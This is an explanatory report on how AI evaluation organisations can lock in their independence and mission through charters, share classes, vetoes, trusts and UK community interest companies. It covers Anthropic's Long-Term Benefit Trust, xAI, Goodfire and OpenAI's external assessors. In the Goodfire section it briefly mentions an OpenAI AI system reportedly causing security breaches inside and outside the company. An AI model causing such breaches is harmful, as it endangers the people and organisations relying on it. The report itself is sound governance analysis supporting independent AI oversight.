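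In a 2024 case about Fox and Snap, the Delaware courts held that a class's separate vote protects only the powers that the charter gives to that class specifically. A class that can elect a director would therefore have no separate vote on deleting the company's purpose clause, unless the charter gave it one.

Luthien's charter authorizes a similar device, a "Class M" director elected by an outside body called a Mission Guardian Entity. Luthien compares this arrangement to the trust that elects some of Anthropic's directors, described in Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Luthien has deferred the appointment and set no deadline for it.

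Until Luthien appoints a guardian, nobody holds this power. If the guardian's right depends on a class of shares that Luthien has not issued, nobody can vote as a holder of those shares against an amendment abolishing it, so the founders could remove the lock before anyone could use it. They have good reason to wait, since a small startup may not know whom to trust with this power, but a deadline for the appointment would make the commitment more convincing.

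### Founders' extra votes

The Delaware Code allows a charter to give some shares more than one vote. Luthien's founders hold Class B shares with seven votes each, which Luthien says gives them "mission-protective control" through early funding rounds.

Suppose two founders own 6 million of these shares between them, which gives them 42 million votes. Everyone else has one vote per share:

| Shares held by others | Founders' share of the company | Founders' share of the votes |
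|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 60% | 91% |
| 14 million | 30% | 75% |
| 24 million | 20% | 64% |
| 42 million | 12.5% | 50% |

The founders keep their majority until other holders have 42 million votes. At that point the founders own one eighth of the 48 million shares. Without the extra votes, they would have lost their majority when others held 6 million shares.

This arrangement protects the founders' control whether or not they use it to serve the mission. With a majority of the votes, they can stop investors from dropping the public benefit, but they can also elect a board that will drop it. They could also sell the company to an AI developer, and they would have a personal reason to do so. If they owned 12.5% of the company and it sold for $50 million, they would receive $6.25 million.

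Founders may also lose control when one of them leaves, because many charters cancel a share's extra votes when its owner sells it. If two founders each held 3 million shares with seven votes per share, and one sold all of theirs under such a rule, the other would have 21 million votes and would lose control once all other shareholders together had that many.

Both Luthien founders have signed pledges committing them to the mission. A pledge may influence the people who sign it, but it does not bind whoever buys their shares. Luthien did not say in its announcement who could enforce the pledges.

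### Vetoes and outside owners

A company can instead give an outside body, such as a charity, one share with the power to block certain decisions. Variant warns that if the wording grants only a right to be consulted, the board can listen and go ahead anyway. It thinks investors will accept a veto over a short list of decisions more readily than an open-ended one, although any veto over a sale reduces the number of possible buyers.

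Fried and Reiter (2026) object in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that guardians who can override investors may do too much as well as too little. They call them "agents without principals" because no one can replace them for bad judgment and no pay scheme can reward them for serving something as open-ended as the good of society. They argue that guardians at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI hurt or endangered investors and also set back their own missions.

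The evidence for this is thin, because Fried and Reiter know of only three companies with guardians of this kind. The objection is also strongest against guardians with broad powers and a vague mission. A charity whose only power is to block an AI developer from buying an evaluator has fewer ways to do harm. Still, the company needs some way to replace a guardian that behaves badly.

A veto also doesn't help against pressure that never reaches a formal vote. Weiss, writing for the corporate governance institute ECGI, argues that investors and founders keep a lot of informal influence because the company needs their money and talent. He adds that outsiders with no financial conflict may still overlook a safety problem because they may know less about the product than the founders do. An evaluator's guardian would work better with at least one person who understands AI testing.

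**A perpetual purpose trust** goes further by owning the voting shares, so its trustees decide every shareholder vote. The trust exists to carry out a stated purpose rather than to serve particular beneficiaries. Patagonia, the outdoor clothing company, put all its voting stock, which is 2% of its equity, in such a trust, and a nonprofit owns the other 98%. Neither the trustees nor the nonprofit acting alone can sell the company for a profit.

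A purpose trust is probably the strongest lock in the table, but few venture investors would accept one, because they need to sell their shares eventually. Patagonia's founder didn't face this obstacle because he had never taken outside money. The trust also relies on its trustees to uphold the purpose, and ordinary shareholders cannot remove them. Its terms therefore need to set out how to replace trustees and who can take them to court if they ignore the purpose. A purpose trust would suit an evaluator that could cover its costs with fees and grants, but not one that needed $10 million from investors to build a monitoring tool.

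### Caps on returns and promises to funders

A company can also cap investors' returns and send the rest to a charity, as OpenAI once did. Suppose an investor pays $10 million for 40% of the hypothetical evaluator and agrees to a cap of ten times that amount, or $100 million. The investor's share reaches the cap when the company is worth $250 million, and any further gain goes to the charity.

An evaluator may never be worth that much. If a developer offered $50 million, the investor would receive $20 million, so the cap would not reduce the temptation to sell. A cap of twice the investment would limit the payout at that price but deter most venture investors.

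Weiss raises other problems with caps in the same ECGI article. Large technology companies often invest for reasons other than profit, such as access to a startup's work, and other investors may be able to earn money through side deals. Owners close to their cap gain little from making the company more valuable, so they may refuse to pay for safety measures that would help its reputation in the long run. A startup that caps its employees' gains will find it harder to recruit.

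Removing a cap on investors' returns would benefit the investors, so requiring their consent does not protect the cap. The charity that receives the returns above the cap needs a veto over any change to it.

A funder can also require **a promise in a grant agreement**, for example that the evaluator will publish its results and remain independent of developers. This is easy to set up and can apply to a company as well as a charity. Apollo still relies on philanthropy for some of its work, so its funders could ask for such terms. The funder can enforce the promise but can also waive it, and the promise usually ends soon after the grant does.

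The penalty may also be too small to matter to a buyer. If the evaluator had to repay a $2 million grant when it sold itself to a developer for $50 million, the repayment would be 4% of the price. A funder has more influence before a sale, while the evaluator still needs the next grant. The hypothetical evaluator gets most of its budget from grants, so a threat not to renew them would be hard to ignore.

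### The UK's statutory asset lock

All these American devices depend on what founders write and who later enforces it. In the UK, the law imposes a mission lock on one type of company, the community interest company (CIC). The Companies (Audit, Investigations and Community Enterprise) Act 2004 created it for businesses that benefit a community.

A CIC generally cannot transfer assets for less than they are worth, except to a charity or another CIC, or for the community's benefit. If it closes, its shareholders can get back what they paid for their shares, but the rest goes to another body with a similar lock. Dividends to private shareholders cannot exceed 35% of the profit available for distribution. An evaluator with $500,000 available could pay them at most $175,000 as a CIC, but all of it as a PBC.

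A CIC's shareholders cannot vote to remove the lock. A CIC may become a charity, but not an ordinary company. It must publish a yearly report on how it has benefited the community. Unlike a Delaware PBC, it also has a public regulator that can investigate it and, in serious cases, replace its directors.

For an AI evaluator, however, the asset lock protects the less important half of the mission. It would stop shareholders from taking the money and the test environments, but it would not require the evaluator to publish an embarrassing result. The regulator considers whether the company's activities benefit the community, and is unlikely to question one report on one model. A CIC also pays tax like an ordinary company and offers venture investors much less profit. It would best suit an evaluator that planned to fund itself from fees and needed to assure customers and the public that no one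 would get rich by selling the company.

### Model clauses for the invented evaluator

The hypothetical evaluator could combine several of these devices if it became a Delaware PBC. Its lawyers would need to add definitions, but the charter might include clauses like these, alongside a specific purpose clause:

> **1. Publication.** The corporation will test a developer's AI system only if it may publish its methods and significant results by the day the developer releases the system, or 180 days after the test ends, whichever comes first. It may withhold details that could help someone cause serious harm. The developer may correct facts and request the removal of trade secrets. The corporation may always disclose who paid, what access it did not get, and whether any restriction affected its conclusions. The Class M director must approve any exception. **2. Developer ownership.** No frontier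 AI developer, and no entity it controls, may own shares or options in the corporation or lend it money. Developers' directors and employees may together hold no more than 5% of the votes. **3. Consent.** The corporation will issue one Class M share, which carries no right to profit. Its holder elects and removes one director. The holder must consent before the corporation merges, changes its legal form, moves to another state, closes, gives up its public benefit status, or sells or exclusively licenses its test environments or most of its assets, and before anyone acquires a majority of the votes. Only a charity that takes no money from AI developers or the corporation may hold the share. The corporation may not buy the share back, but shareholders with 80% of the votes may transfer it to another charity named in this charter. **4. Amendment.** Any change to these clauses, whether by amendment,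 merger or other means, requires the consent of the Class M holder and of shareholders with 80% of the votes.

The publication clause builds on terms that evaluators have already negotiated. For its pilot with OpenAI, Transluce has editorial control of its report. OpenAI can see the report in advance and ask Transluce to remove non-public information, but Transluce may tell the public if the removals meaningfully affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency".

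An evaluator may need such rights within weeks. Apollo announced its pilot on November 16 and by December 4 was saying publicly that OpenAI had narrowed it. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), the limits might leave Apollo unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users. An evaluator that isn't allowed to discuss such limits might have to publish an inconclusive report without explaining why.

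The evaluator would also lose some work, because the clause would rule out tests that stay secret indefinitely, and a developer that wanted one could hire a commercial red-teaming firm instead. If one of the five customers paying $600,000 left, the evaluator would lose about $160,000 a year in profit. Even Transluce's pilot would need an exception, because OpenAI does not allow Transluce to publish results about models available only internally. The Class M director could approve such an exception when the access was worth the restriction.

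The ownership clause turns a policy like Apollo's into a charter rule. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out investments and miscellaneous grants, outside evaluation contracts, from organizations that Apollo evaluates or expects to evaluate. Apollo also refuses payment that depends on the result of a test. A company's board can normally change such policies on its own, but the evaluator would need both approvals in clause 4 to change its charter rule.

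Choosing the holder of the Class M share is harder than writing the clause. The charity that sold the evaluator its software is a poor choice if it took part of the price in shares, because it would profit from a sale it is supposed to judge impartially. If it owned 10% of the company, for example, it would receive $5 million from a $50 million sale to a developer. A separate charity with its own funding would be safer. As a shareholder, it could ask a court to stop a sale that lacked its required consent.

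The 80% threshold lets anyone with more than 20% of the votes block a change to the clauses. This protects the mission if the founders' stake falls to 25%, but it could let one stubborn investor block a sensible change, such as updating the definition of a frontier AI developer. The power to transfer the Class M share responds to Fried and Reiter's worry about bad guardians. Shareholders could replace the charity without abolishing the veto, but they would have to choose the replacement from a list the founders drew up in advance.

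The best time to adopt the clauses is before anyone buys shares. Under the Delaware Code, a majority of a company's directors can amend its charter without a shareholder vote until the company receives its first payment for stock. After that, the founders would need shareholders to approve the clauses, and new investors could refuse to invest unless the company drops them.

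## Whether mission locks hold when investors and buyers arrive

Founders can write almost any clause while they own the whole company. Investors later acquire their own rights, some of which can defeat a badly drafted lock.

### What investors normally obtain

Suppose the invented evaluator has become a Delaware PBC and sells a 25% stake to a venture fund for $10 million. At that price, the company is worth $40 million, including the new money.

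The fund would normally buy preferred shares, which carry rights that the founders' common shares lack. The main one is usually a liquidation preference. In a sale, the fund can take back its $10 million before other shareholders receive anything, or convert to common shares and take 25% of the price. Converting pays better once the price passes $40 million. If the evaluator sold for $16 million, the fund would take $10 million and everyone else would share $6 million.

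The fund would also want a board seat. A board of three might then consist of a founder, the fund's nominee and a mission director.

Protective provisions let the fund veto listed decisions, typically a sale, a charter change, heavy borrowing or new shares that rank ahead of its own. These vetoes can work against the mission. Suppose a developer bids $200 million for an evaluator, and a buyer that promises to keep publishing the evaluator's results bids $150 million. A PBC's board could probably choose the lower bid, but the fund would receive $12.5 million less and could block the sale. Shareholders can generally vote for whatever pays them most, because the duty to balance interests falls on directors.

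A drag-along right stops small shareholders from holding up a sale. Shareholders agree in advance that if certain parties approve a sale, everyone else must support it and sell on the same terms. Those parties are usually the board, the investors and a majority of the common shareholders.

Weiss explains that the usual division of control between founders and investors helps people with different skills, time horizons and appetites for risk to trust each other. A mission lock adds someone with no money at stake to this arrangement.

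Most venture funds last about ten years and then have to return money to their own investors, so a fund that invested in its fourth year has about six years to find a buyer. If its $10 million became $50 million in four years, the fund would earn about 50% a year. To earn the same rate over eight years, it would need $250 million, so the evaluator would have to be worth $1 billion.

### A $200 million offer

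Four years after the investment, an AI developer offers $200 million in cash for the evaluator. The fund would receive $50 million for its 25%, and the founders $100 million for their 50%. The evaluator's 25 employees own 20% and would receive $1.6 million each on average. Early backers own the other 5%.

The developer proposes a merger, the usual way to buy a whole company. Delaware law requires approval from the board and from the holders of a majority of the voting shares. Any further consents depend on the charter and the shareholders' agreement. Suppose this evaluator has also adopted the model clauses, except for the ban on developers as owners:

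| Consent | Who decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Board approval | The founder, the fund's nominee and the mission director | Approved 2–1, with the mission director against |
| Shareholder vote | Holders of a majority of the votes | Approved; the founders and the fund have 75% |
| Protective provision | The fund | Approved |
| Drag-along | No further vote; the agreement binds those who signed it | Employees and early backers must sell too |
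| Class M consent | The charity that holds the Class M share | Refused, so the merger cannot go ahead |

The mission director loses the vote even though nobody has broken a rule. The other two directors can argue that the developer's computing power would improve the evaluator's tests, and the PBC statute gives them broad discretion to make that judgment. The mission director could win by persuading the founder, but the founder would then give up a share of $100 million.

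The charity can block the merger on its own. Its share entitles it to none of the price, so a higher offer gives it no financial reason to agree.

The charity could still lose its veto by signing the same drag-along agreement as everyone else, which might commit it to consent to any sale that the board, the fund and the founders approved. The agreement should therefore exempt the Class M share.

The 80% vote that can move the Class M share to another listed charity is another weak point. The founders and the fund have 75%, so they need only the early backers' 5% to replace a charity that refuses an offer. The list should include only charities that the founders would trust to turn down a large offer.

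The developer could also avoid a merger by offering jobs to the evaluator's best researchers and paying for a nonexclusive license to its test environments. The model consent clause covers only exclusive licenses, so the board could approve this deal 2–1. The founders could extend the clause to any large license to a developer, but no charter can stop researchers from changing jobs.

A security company would be a less worrying buyer than a developer because it would not own the models under test. But it might sell other products to the developers of those models and want to keep them happy. It would also become the evaluator's controlling shareholder, so the charity should consent only if the publication clause and the Class M share survive the sale.

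### Goodfire turns down OpenAI

The closest real case to this offer is OpenAI's approach to Goodfire, the PBC that studies the inner workings of AI models. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, and other company leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026. OpenAI staff were trying at the time to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company.

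The talks covered a possible acquisition or partnership. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who once worked at OpenAI.

Mowshowitz relates that Goodfire reportedly turned down OpenAI's offer because it thought it could be more valuable without the deal. "More valuable" could mean more useful for AI safety or worth more than $5 billion to shareholders. Either way, the reported reason was a judgment about value, not a legal obstacle such as a charter veto. Owners who want to refuse an offer don't need a lock to do so, so the episode is weak evidence for or against mission locks.

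The case is better evidence about who owns evaluators. Anthropic has invested in Goodfire, and if it owned even 1%, a $5 billion sale would have brought it $50 million. In November, Goodfire agreed to analyze OpenAI's models from inside the company, so it now has one frontier developer as an investor and a competing one as a partner. The hypothetical evaluator's ownership clause would rule out an investment like Anthropic's but not work like Goodfire's for OpenAI.

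### xAI drops its public benefit

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, gave up its mission lock although no buyer was involved. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, xAI incorporated in Nevada as an ordinary company in March 2023 and became a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of a PBC, the next month. Its stated purpose was to have "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole".

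In May 2024, xAI amended its charter again and dropped its benefit corporation status. It did not announce the change, which became widely known only in August 2025. In the meantime, xAI sued OpenAI and described itself in court as a Nevada benefit corporation, most recently in May 2025.

Such a broad purpose would have done little to restrain xAI anyway, but the case shows that a public filing exposes a broken promise only if someone reads it. The invented evaluator could require itself to tell funders, customers and the public 60 days before any vote to change its mission clauses. An outside body with a veto would also learn of the change, because the evaluator would need its consent.

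### OpenAI's board in November 2023

In 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit had stronger formal powers than any mission director, because it controlled the whole business and no investor could outvote it.

On November 17, 2023, the board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that employees then revolted, investors applied heavy pressure, and Altman returned four days later, after which most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

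The board's legal power was enough for the firing to take effect. But the directors could not run OpenAI without its staff and its investors' money, and both groups made that clear without needing a vote.

The board accused Altman of a lack of candor, not of endangering the mission, so the crisis doesn't clearly show whether a mission lock holds. People still dispute what happened inside the board, and an independent review later pointed to a breakdown in trust. More of the staff might have supported the board if it had made a specific, well-documented safety complaint.

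An evaluator would be just as exposed to a staff revolt. If the charity blocked the $200 million sale, it would cost the average employee $1.6 million. The evaluator has only 25 employees, so if ten of them quit, it might no longer be able to run tests.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which builds the Claude models, listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026. Its filings made public much more about a mission lock than private companies usually reveal. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before the sale, sets out five classes of shares:

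| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One vote per share | Yes |
| F | A company formed by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mostly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

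The general vote decides most questions that go to shareholders. The founders keep 50.1% of that vote however many Class A shares the company sells, but they must act as a group. If a majority of the remaining founders cannot agree, their votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

Anthropic's trust, which exists to keep the company to its public benefit, gained the power to elect directors in stages that depended on time and on how much money Anthropic raised. Since February 2026 it has had the right to elect four of the seven directors, although one of those seats needs an additional approval. The general vote decides the other three. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes these rules and how the trust chooses its members. The trust has places for five trustees, one of which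 was vacant at the time of the final prospectus. Existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit.

Anthropic designed the trust so that trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trustees have backgrounds in fields such as national security and public policy. The newest, Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs, joined in October 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

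A trust with the right to elect a majority of the board may still lack one if a seat is empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, found that the trust had filled only three of its four seats by early October. The fourth had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. Under the charter at the time, CEO Dario Amodei would normally have had the deciding vote if the trust's three directors had disagreed with the other three. An evaluator's charter should set a deadline for filling a mission director's seat, and perhaps let the remaining mission directors cast the missing vote until then.

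The trustees also have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's account of the S-1, so their power lies mainly in choosing directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) instead describes the trust as opaque and able to stop company decisions. Before the listing, the trustees also had a right to advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares. Notice gives the trust time to object through its directors, but not a veto.

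*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) described three ways to amend the trust. The trustees could agree on a change with the shareholders, or with the directors until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the directors. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could also make a change without the trustees' agreement. The required supermajority was to grow over time, as Anthropic's technology became more powerful and commitment mattered more.

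The last route was a deliberate safeguard against bad trustees, but outsiders could not judge how easy it was to use. The charter in force in October did not contain this override, so loops inferred that it was in the trust agreement, which was not public.

Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders leave. On this reading, the lock holds against outside shareholders as long as the founders want it to, and grows stronger after they leave.

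An evaluator should be wary of copying that override, because the founders and employees who could remove the lock would also gain the most from removing it. In the $200 million offer, they would receive $140 million between them.

Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4% just after the offering, before counting the underwriters' extra shares. These stakes carry no general vote, but Google also has influence through funding. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, according to the exhibits to the October filing, Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Delaying a model for safety reasons could make such targets harder to meet.

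Anthropic's suppliers also have contractual rights that determine when it can draw on financing and what happens if it does not pay rent. Zinner cautions that these rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to apply pressure. Still, Anthropic's contracts require it to pay about $70.7 billion in the year after September 30, 2026, and trustees cannot cancel those payments by vote.

### Why formal control may not be enough

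Weiss argues that a mission lock deserves support only if it leads a company to take safety more seriously than it otherwise would and does not destroy the company's ability to attract money and talent. He doubts that the best-known locks meet either condition.

His main reason is that whoever supplies a company's money, staff or computing power gains informal influence over it. Even a director who cares only about the public may give in to that influence if the company would otherwise fail.

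The invented evaluator could face this choice within a few months of blocking the sale. The fund might refuse to invest more, and researchers who had expected $1.6 million might leave. The charity might then conclude that an evaluator owned by a developer was better for the public than no evaluator, and give up the mission even though it still held its veto.

Mission locks can also reduce founders' motivation. In the ECGI article, Weiss suggests that founders may put less time and effort into research if outsiders can replace them. This effect would probably be small for a lock that only blocks certain sales and larger for one that controls the whole board.

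Weiss does not judge whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's arrangements succeeded, because two companies are too few to support general conclusions. He does not think such structures are bound to fail, but he suggests they may work better for publicizing a commitment to safety than for enforcing it.

He advises policymakers to look beyond the legal form and ask who holds power in the particular company. He also mentions agreements in which shareholders promise not to sue directors for putting safety first. These could reassure a director worried about being sued, but they would not give a researcher a reason to stay or a fund a reason to keep investing.

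An evaluator's founders can deal with some of those incentives. A reserve of $8 million would cover a year's budget and make a threat to withhold money less urgent. The founders could also let the fund sell its shares without a sale of the whole company. Another investor might pay $30 million for the stake that the developer valued at $50 million. The fund would still triple its money, and the evaluator would stay independent.

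Staff are harder to satisfy this way. The company could pay them more in salary and less in shares, or give them part of its yearly profit. But an evaluator that makes $800,000 a year before tax could not come close to matching $1.6 million each, so it would still depend on hiring people who would rather publish than sell.

### What an imperfect lock can do

Even a breakable lock can delay a decision, expose it to criticism, or put off investors who would have fought it.

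Delaying a sale or restructuring gives other people time to act. After OpenAI announced its December 2024 plan to end its nonprofit's control, critics and two attorneys general had time to pressure the company into changing it. A four-day crisis like the one in 2023 is too short for that. If an evaluator had to wait 90 days before any sale, a rival bidder or a group of funders could have enough time to make another offer.

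Public exposure works less reliably, as xAI's unnoticed amendment shows. It worked better when Anthropic sold shares, because securities law made the company publish rules that outsiders had been asking to see. Critics could then read them closely. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), for example, reported that the filing gave the company "wiggle room" on its mission. A small evaluator will probably never list its shares, so it would have to publish its charter and shareholder agreements voluntarily.

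The most valuable effect of a mission lock may be selecting investors who accept it, because this happens before any money changes hands. Investors in Anthropic knew that the trust would elect most of the board and that the founders would control the general vote. They still put about $107 billion into the public offering and a private sale alongside it, excluding the underwriters' extra shares. The stock closed at $88.91 on November 20, above its offer price of $83.

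Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned that Anthropic's PBC status might lead some investors to value the stock less. Investors still provided capital despite the lock. They may have valued the company less because of it, but nobody can observe what Anthropic would have been worth without a trust.

This is weaker evidence for other companies. Weiss counts Anthropic and OpenAI as "celebrity startups" whose talent and fame let them impose terms that other founders could not. An evaluator has less bargaining power, but it also needs far less money. It needs one fund to invest $10 million on its terms, and if a fund objects to the Class M share, the evaluator learns that the fund would likely support a sale to a developer.

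Choosing an investor who supports the mission may protect it only for a time. The fund may sell its stake, or its partners may leave and their successors may care more about returns. A shared understanding with the first investor will not bind later shareholders, so the charter should do so.

### Applying the developers' cases to evaluators

Among these companies, only Goodfire does work that resembles an evaluator's. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are AI developers, so their experience applies to evaluators more in some respects than in others.

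Of the pressures on Anthropic, the one from suppliers applies least to the hypothetical evaluator. Anthropic needs tens of billions of dollars for computing power, while the evaluator spends $8 million a year and could do without venture money if it dropped the monitoring tool or developed it slowly.

Staff can put almost as much pressure on a small evaluator as on a large organization, because it can lose its expertise in a week if they leave. But a small evaluator attracts much less public attention, so it needs someone with a duty to monitor it, such as the charity that holds the Class M share.

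Evaluators also face a pressure that developers do not, because their most likely buyers control the models they test. A developer whose $200 million offer failed could end its $1 million contract with the evaluator, and the evaluator could survive that. Losing early access to the developer's new models as well would be much worse, because no charter clause can compel a developer to share them. A founder voting on the offer would know this, and so would the charity.

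## Judging an evaluator's independence from its documents

Funders, regulators and journalists rarely see a developer threaten to cut off an evaluator's access, so they have to judge the evaluator's independence mainly from documents. The evaluator's legal form determines which documents exist.

### What to read

| Document | What to look for | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Charity: Form 990, the yearly return to the IRS | Income from services compared with gifts; leaders' pay; deals with insiders; related companies; the public support percentage | Customers' names and, for a public charity, donors' names |
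| Charity: Form 990-T | Profit from unrelated business, such as confidential tests | Who paid |
| Charity: donor list or funding policy | Gifts from developers, their employees and their investors | Anything the charity prefers not to publish |
| Company: charter and amendments | The public benefit; classes of shares; who elects directors; the vote needed to change the mission | Most shareholders' names, and private agreements among them |
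| Company: Form D, a federal notice of a private fundraising | Amount raised; directors and executives | Investors' names |
| PBC: benefit report | Fixed measures, such as how many results the company held back | Possibly everything, because the company may send it only to shareholders |
| Any form: conflict-of-interest policy | Rules on shares, past jobs, job offers and family | How often the evaluator makes exceptions |
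| Any form: published contract terms | Who pays; who approves staff; what the developer can remove or delay | Terms the developer wants to keep secret |

Form 990 is informative, but it can be filed long after the events it covers. A charity that uses the calendar year can file its 2026 return as late as November 2027, so the public may not learn of a gift received in January 2026 for almost two years. Charities also report income by type, not by customer, so a reader who saw that the invented evaluator earned $3 million from testing could not tell that one client had paid $1 million of it.

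Anyone can ask a charity for its recent returns, but a public charity may remove donors' names first. Readers can find some of those names in the public returns of private foundations, which must list their grants. They can't identify a donor this way if the money came through a donor-advised fund, an account that a donor opens at another charity, because that charity appears as the giver. A fiscally sponsored project usually has no return of its own.

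Readers assessing a company should order copies of every version of its charter, since the latest one may not show what the company used to promise. xAI dropped its public benefit status, and the change was in a public file for over a year before most people noticed.

The biggest gap in a PBC's public documents is the list of owners. Startups announce the investors they are proud of and need not name the rest. Before making a grant, a funder can ask for the full list and the latest benefit report, and a refusal would be a good reason to hesitate. The law requires charities to disclose more than companies, but a PBC can voluntarily disclose as much as a charity.

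### What current standards ask

In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organizations, published AEF-1, a standard for independent outside evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, quotes its main rules on independence. The developer whose system is being tested must not exercise "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. The evaluator must also disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any stake a competitor of the developer holds in it. A checklist covers whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

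A completed checklist lets readers compare evaluators on the same questions. METR filled one in for its Frontier Risk Report.

The forum's open letter of September 2026 sets stricter conditions for evaluators embedded in a developer. At a minimum, the AI Evaluator Forum wants them to meet three conditions:

- No frontier developer owns or governs them.
- They have no "other significant commercial business" with frontier developers.
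- They accept no payment or reward that depends on their findings.

The letter also asks for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Developers could redact a report only for a limited time and only to protect certain interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security. More than 100 people signed in a personal capacity.

Neither the letter nor the AEF-1 rules on control and conflicts call for a particular legal form. The letter's signatories include the heads of several charities and of two PBCs, Humane Intelligence and Alpha Governance. Daniel Kokotajlo, Apollo's mission director, signed too.

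Government-backed commitments also seem to leave legal form open. OpenAI presented its November 2026 program as fulfilling its White House accord commitment on outside assessment, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. The program has two charities and two PBCs, so OpenAI evidently did not think the accord required either form.

Developers can follow the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The code calls for qualified, independent outside evaluators with "appropriate" access, but describes that access only in broad terms. Either a charity or a company could meet these expectations. The vague wording on access is a more serious problem for evaluators than legal form, because developers often give them limited information and too little time.

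### When the evaluator also sells tools

The letter's condition on commercial business is the hardest of the three to apply. The word "other" suggests that a developer may pay for the embedded evaluation itself if the fee does not depend on the findings. The developer cannot also be a major customer for something else.

Suppose the invented evaluator embeds staff with its largest client, which already pays it $1 million a year for confidential tests. Those tests count as other business, and they bring in 12.5% of the evaluator's budget and a third of its fees. Most readers would call that significant, so the evaluator would have to give up either the tests or the embedded work, whether it was a charity or a company.

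Smaller sales are harder to judge because the letter sets no threshold. If the client instead paid $80,000 a year for the monitoring tool, that would be only 1% of the evaluator's budget. But if the tool's total sales were $200,000, the client would account for 40% of them, and the product team would badly want to keep that client. A sensible test would include both percentages and any larger sale under negotiation.

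Putting the tool in a subsidiary should not change the answer, so readers should add the subsidiary's sales to the parent's.

The condition also doesn't cover an evaluator whose own tool is part of the assessment. Goodfire will use its own platform to analyze OpenAI's models. If OpenAI paid for this, Goodfire could say that it had no *other* business with OpenAI. The conflict would be much the same as if Goodfire had sold the software separately, because OpenAI, if satisfied, might keep using the platform after the assessment. The forum could fix this by counting any product that the developer may keep buying as other business.

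Apollo promotes a product called Watcher on its website, including on the page where Apollo Research announced its pilot with OpenAI. A large contract with OpenAI would breach the letter's condition, but selling Watcher to ordinary businesses would not. Transluce, a charity, can face the same problem because its policy lets developers pay for its products.

### OpenAI's four assessors

| Assessor | Form | Owners or donors | Payment | Publication |
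|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | PBC | Investors led by 50Y | Its policy allows fees for evaluations, but not fees that depend on the result | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions |
| Goodfire | PBC | Investors, including Anthropic | OpenAI's description of the work does not mention a fee | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| METR | Charity | Foundations and wealthy individuals | Its policy bars money from AI companies | A public report |
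| Transluce | Charity | Donors, including developers' employees | None; OpenAI covers computing costs | A public report, without results on internal-only models |

Transluce has published unusually detailed terms for its pilot with OpenAI. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December and covers a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It also decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

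The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit. A developer's newest and most capable models are often internal, so the public may learn least about the most important ones. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can stop a release. This is a safeguard, but it is weaker than publication because the foundation's board overlaps with the company's.

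Apollo's terms are better in one respect and more restrictive in another. The terms Mowshowitz quotes let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Transluce describes OpenAI's right to request redactions more broadly, as covering intellectual property and other non-public information.

Under the restriction, Apollo can publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so. Employees not on a pre-approved list may contact Apollo's staff, but Apollo must then involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with bad news might reasonably keep quiet.

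Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read messages on OpenAI's internal Slack. Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that.

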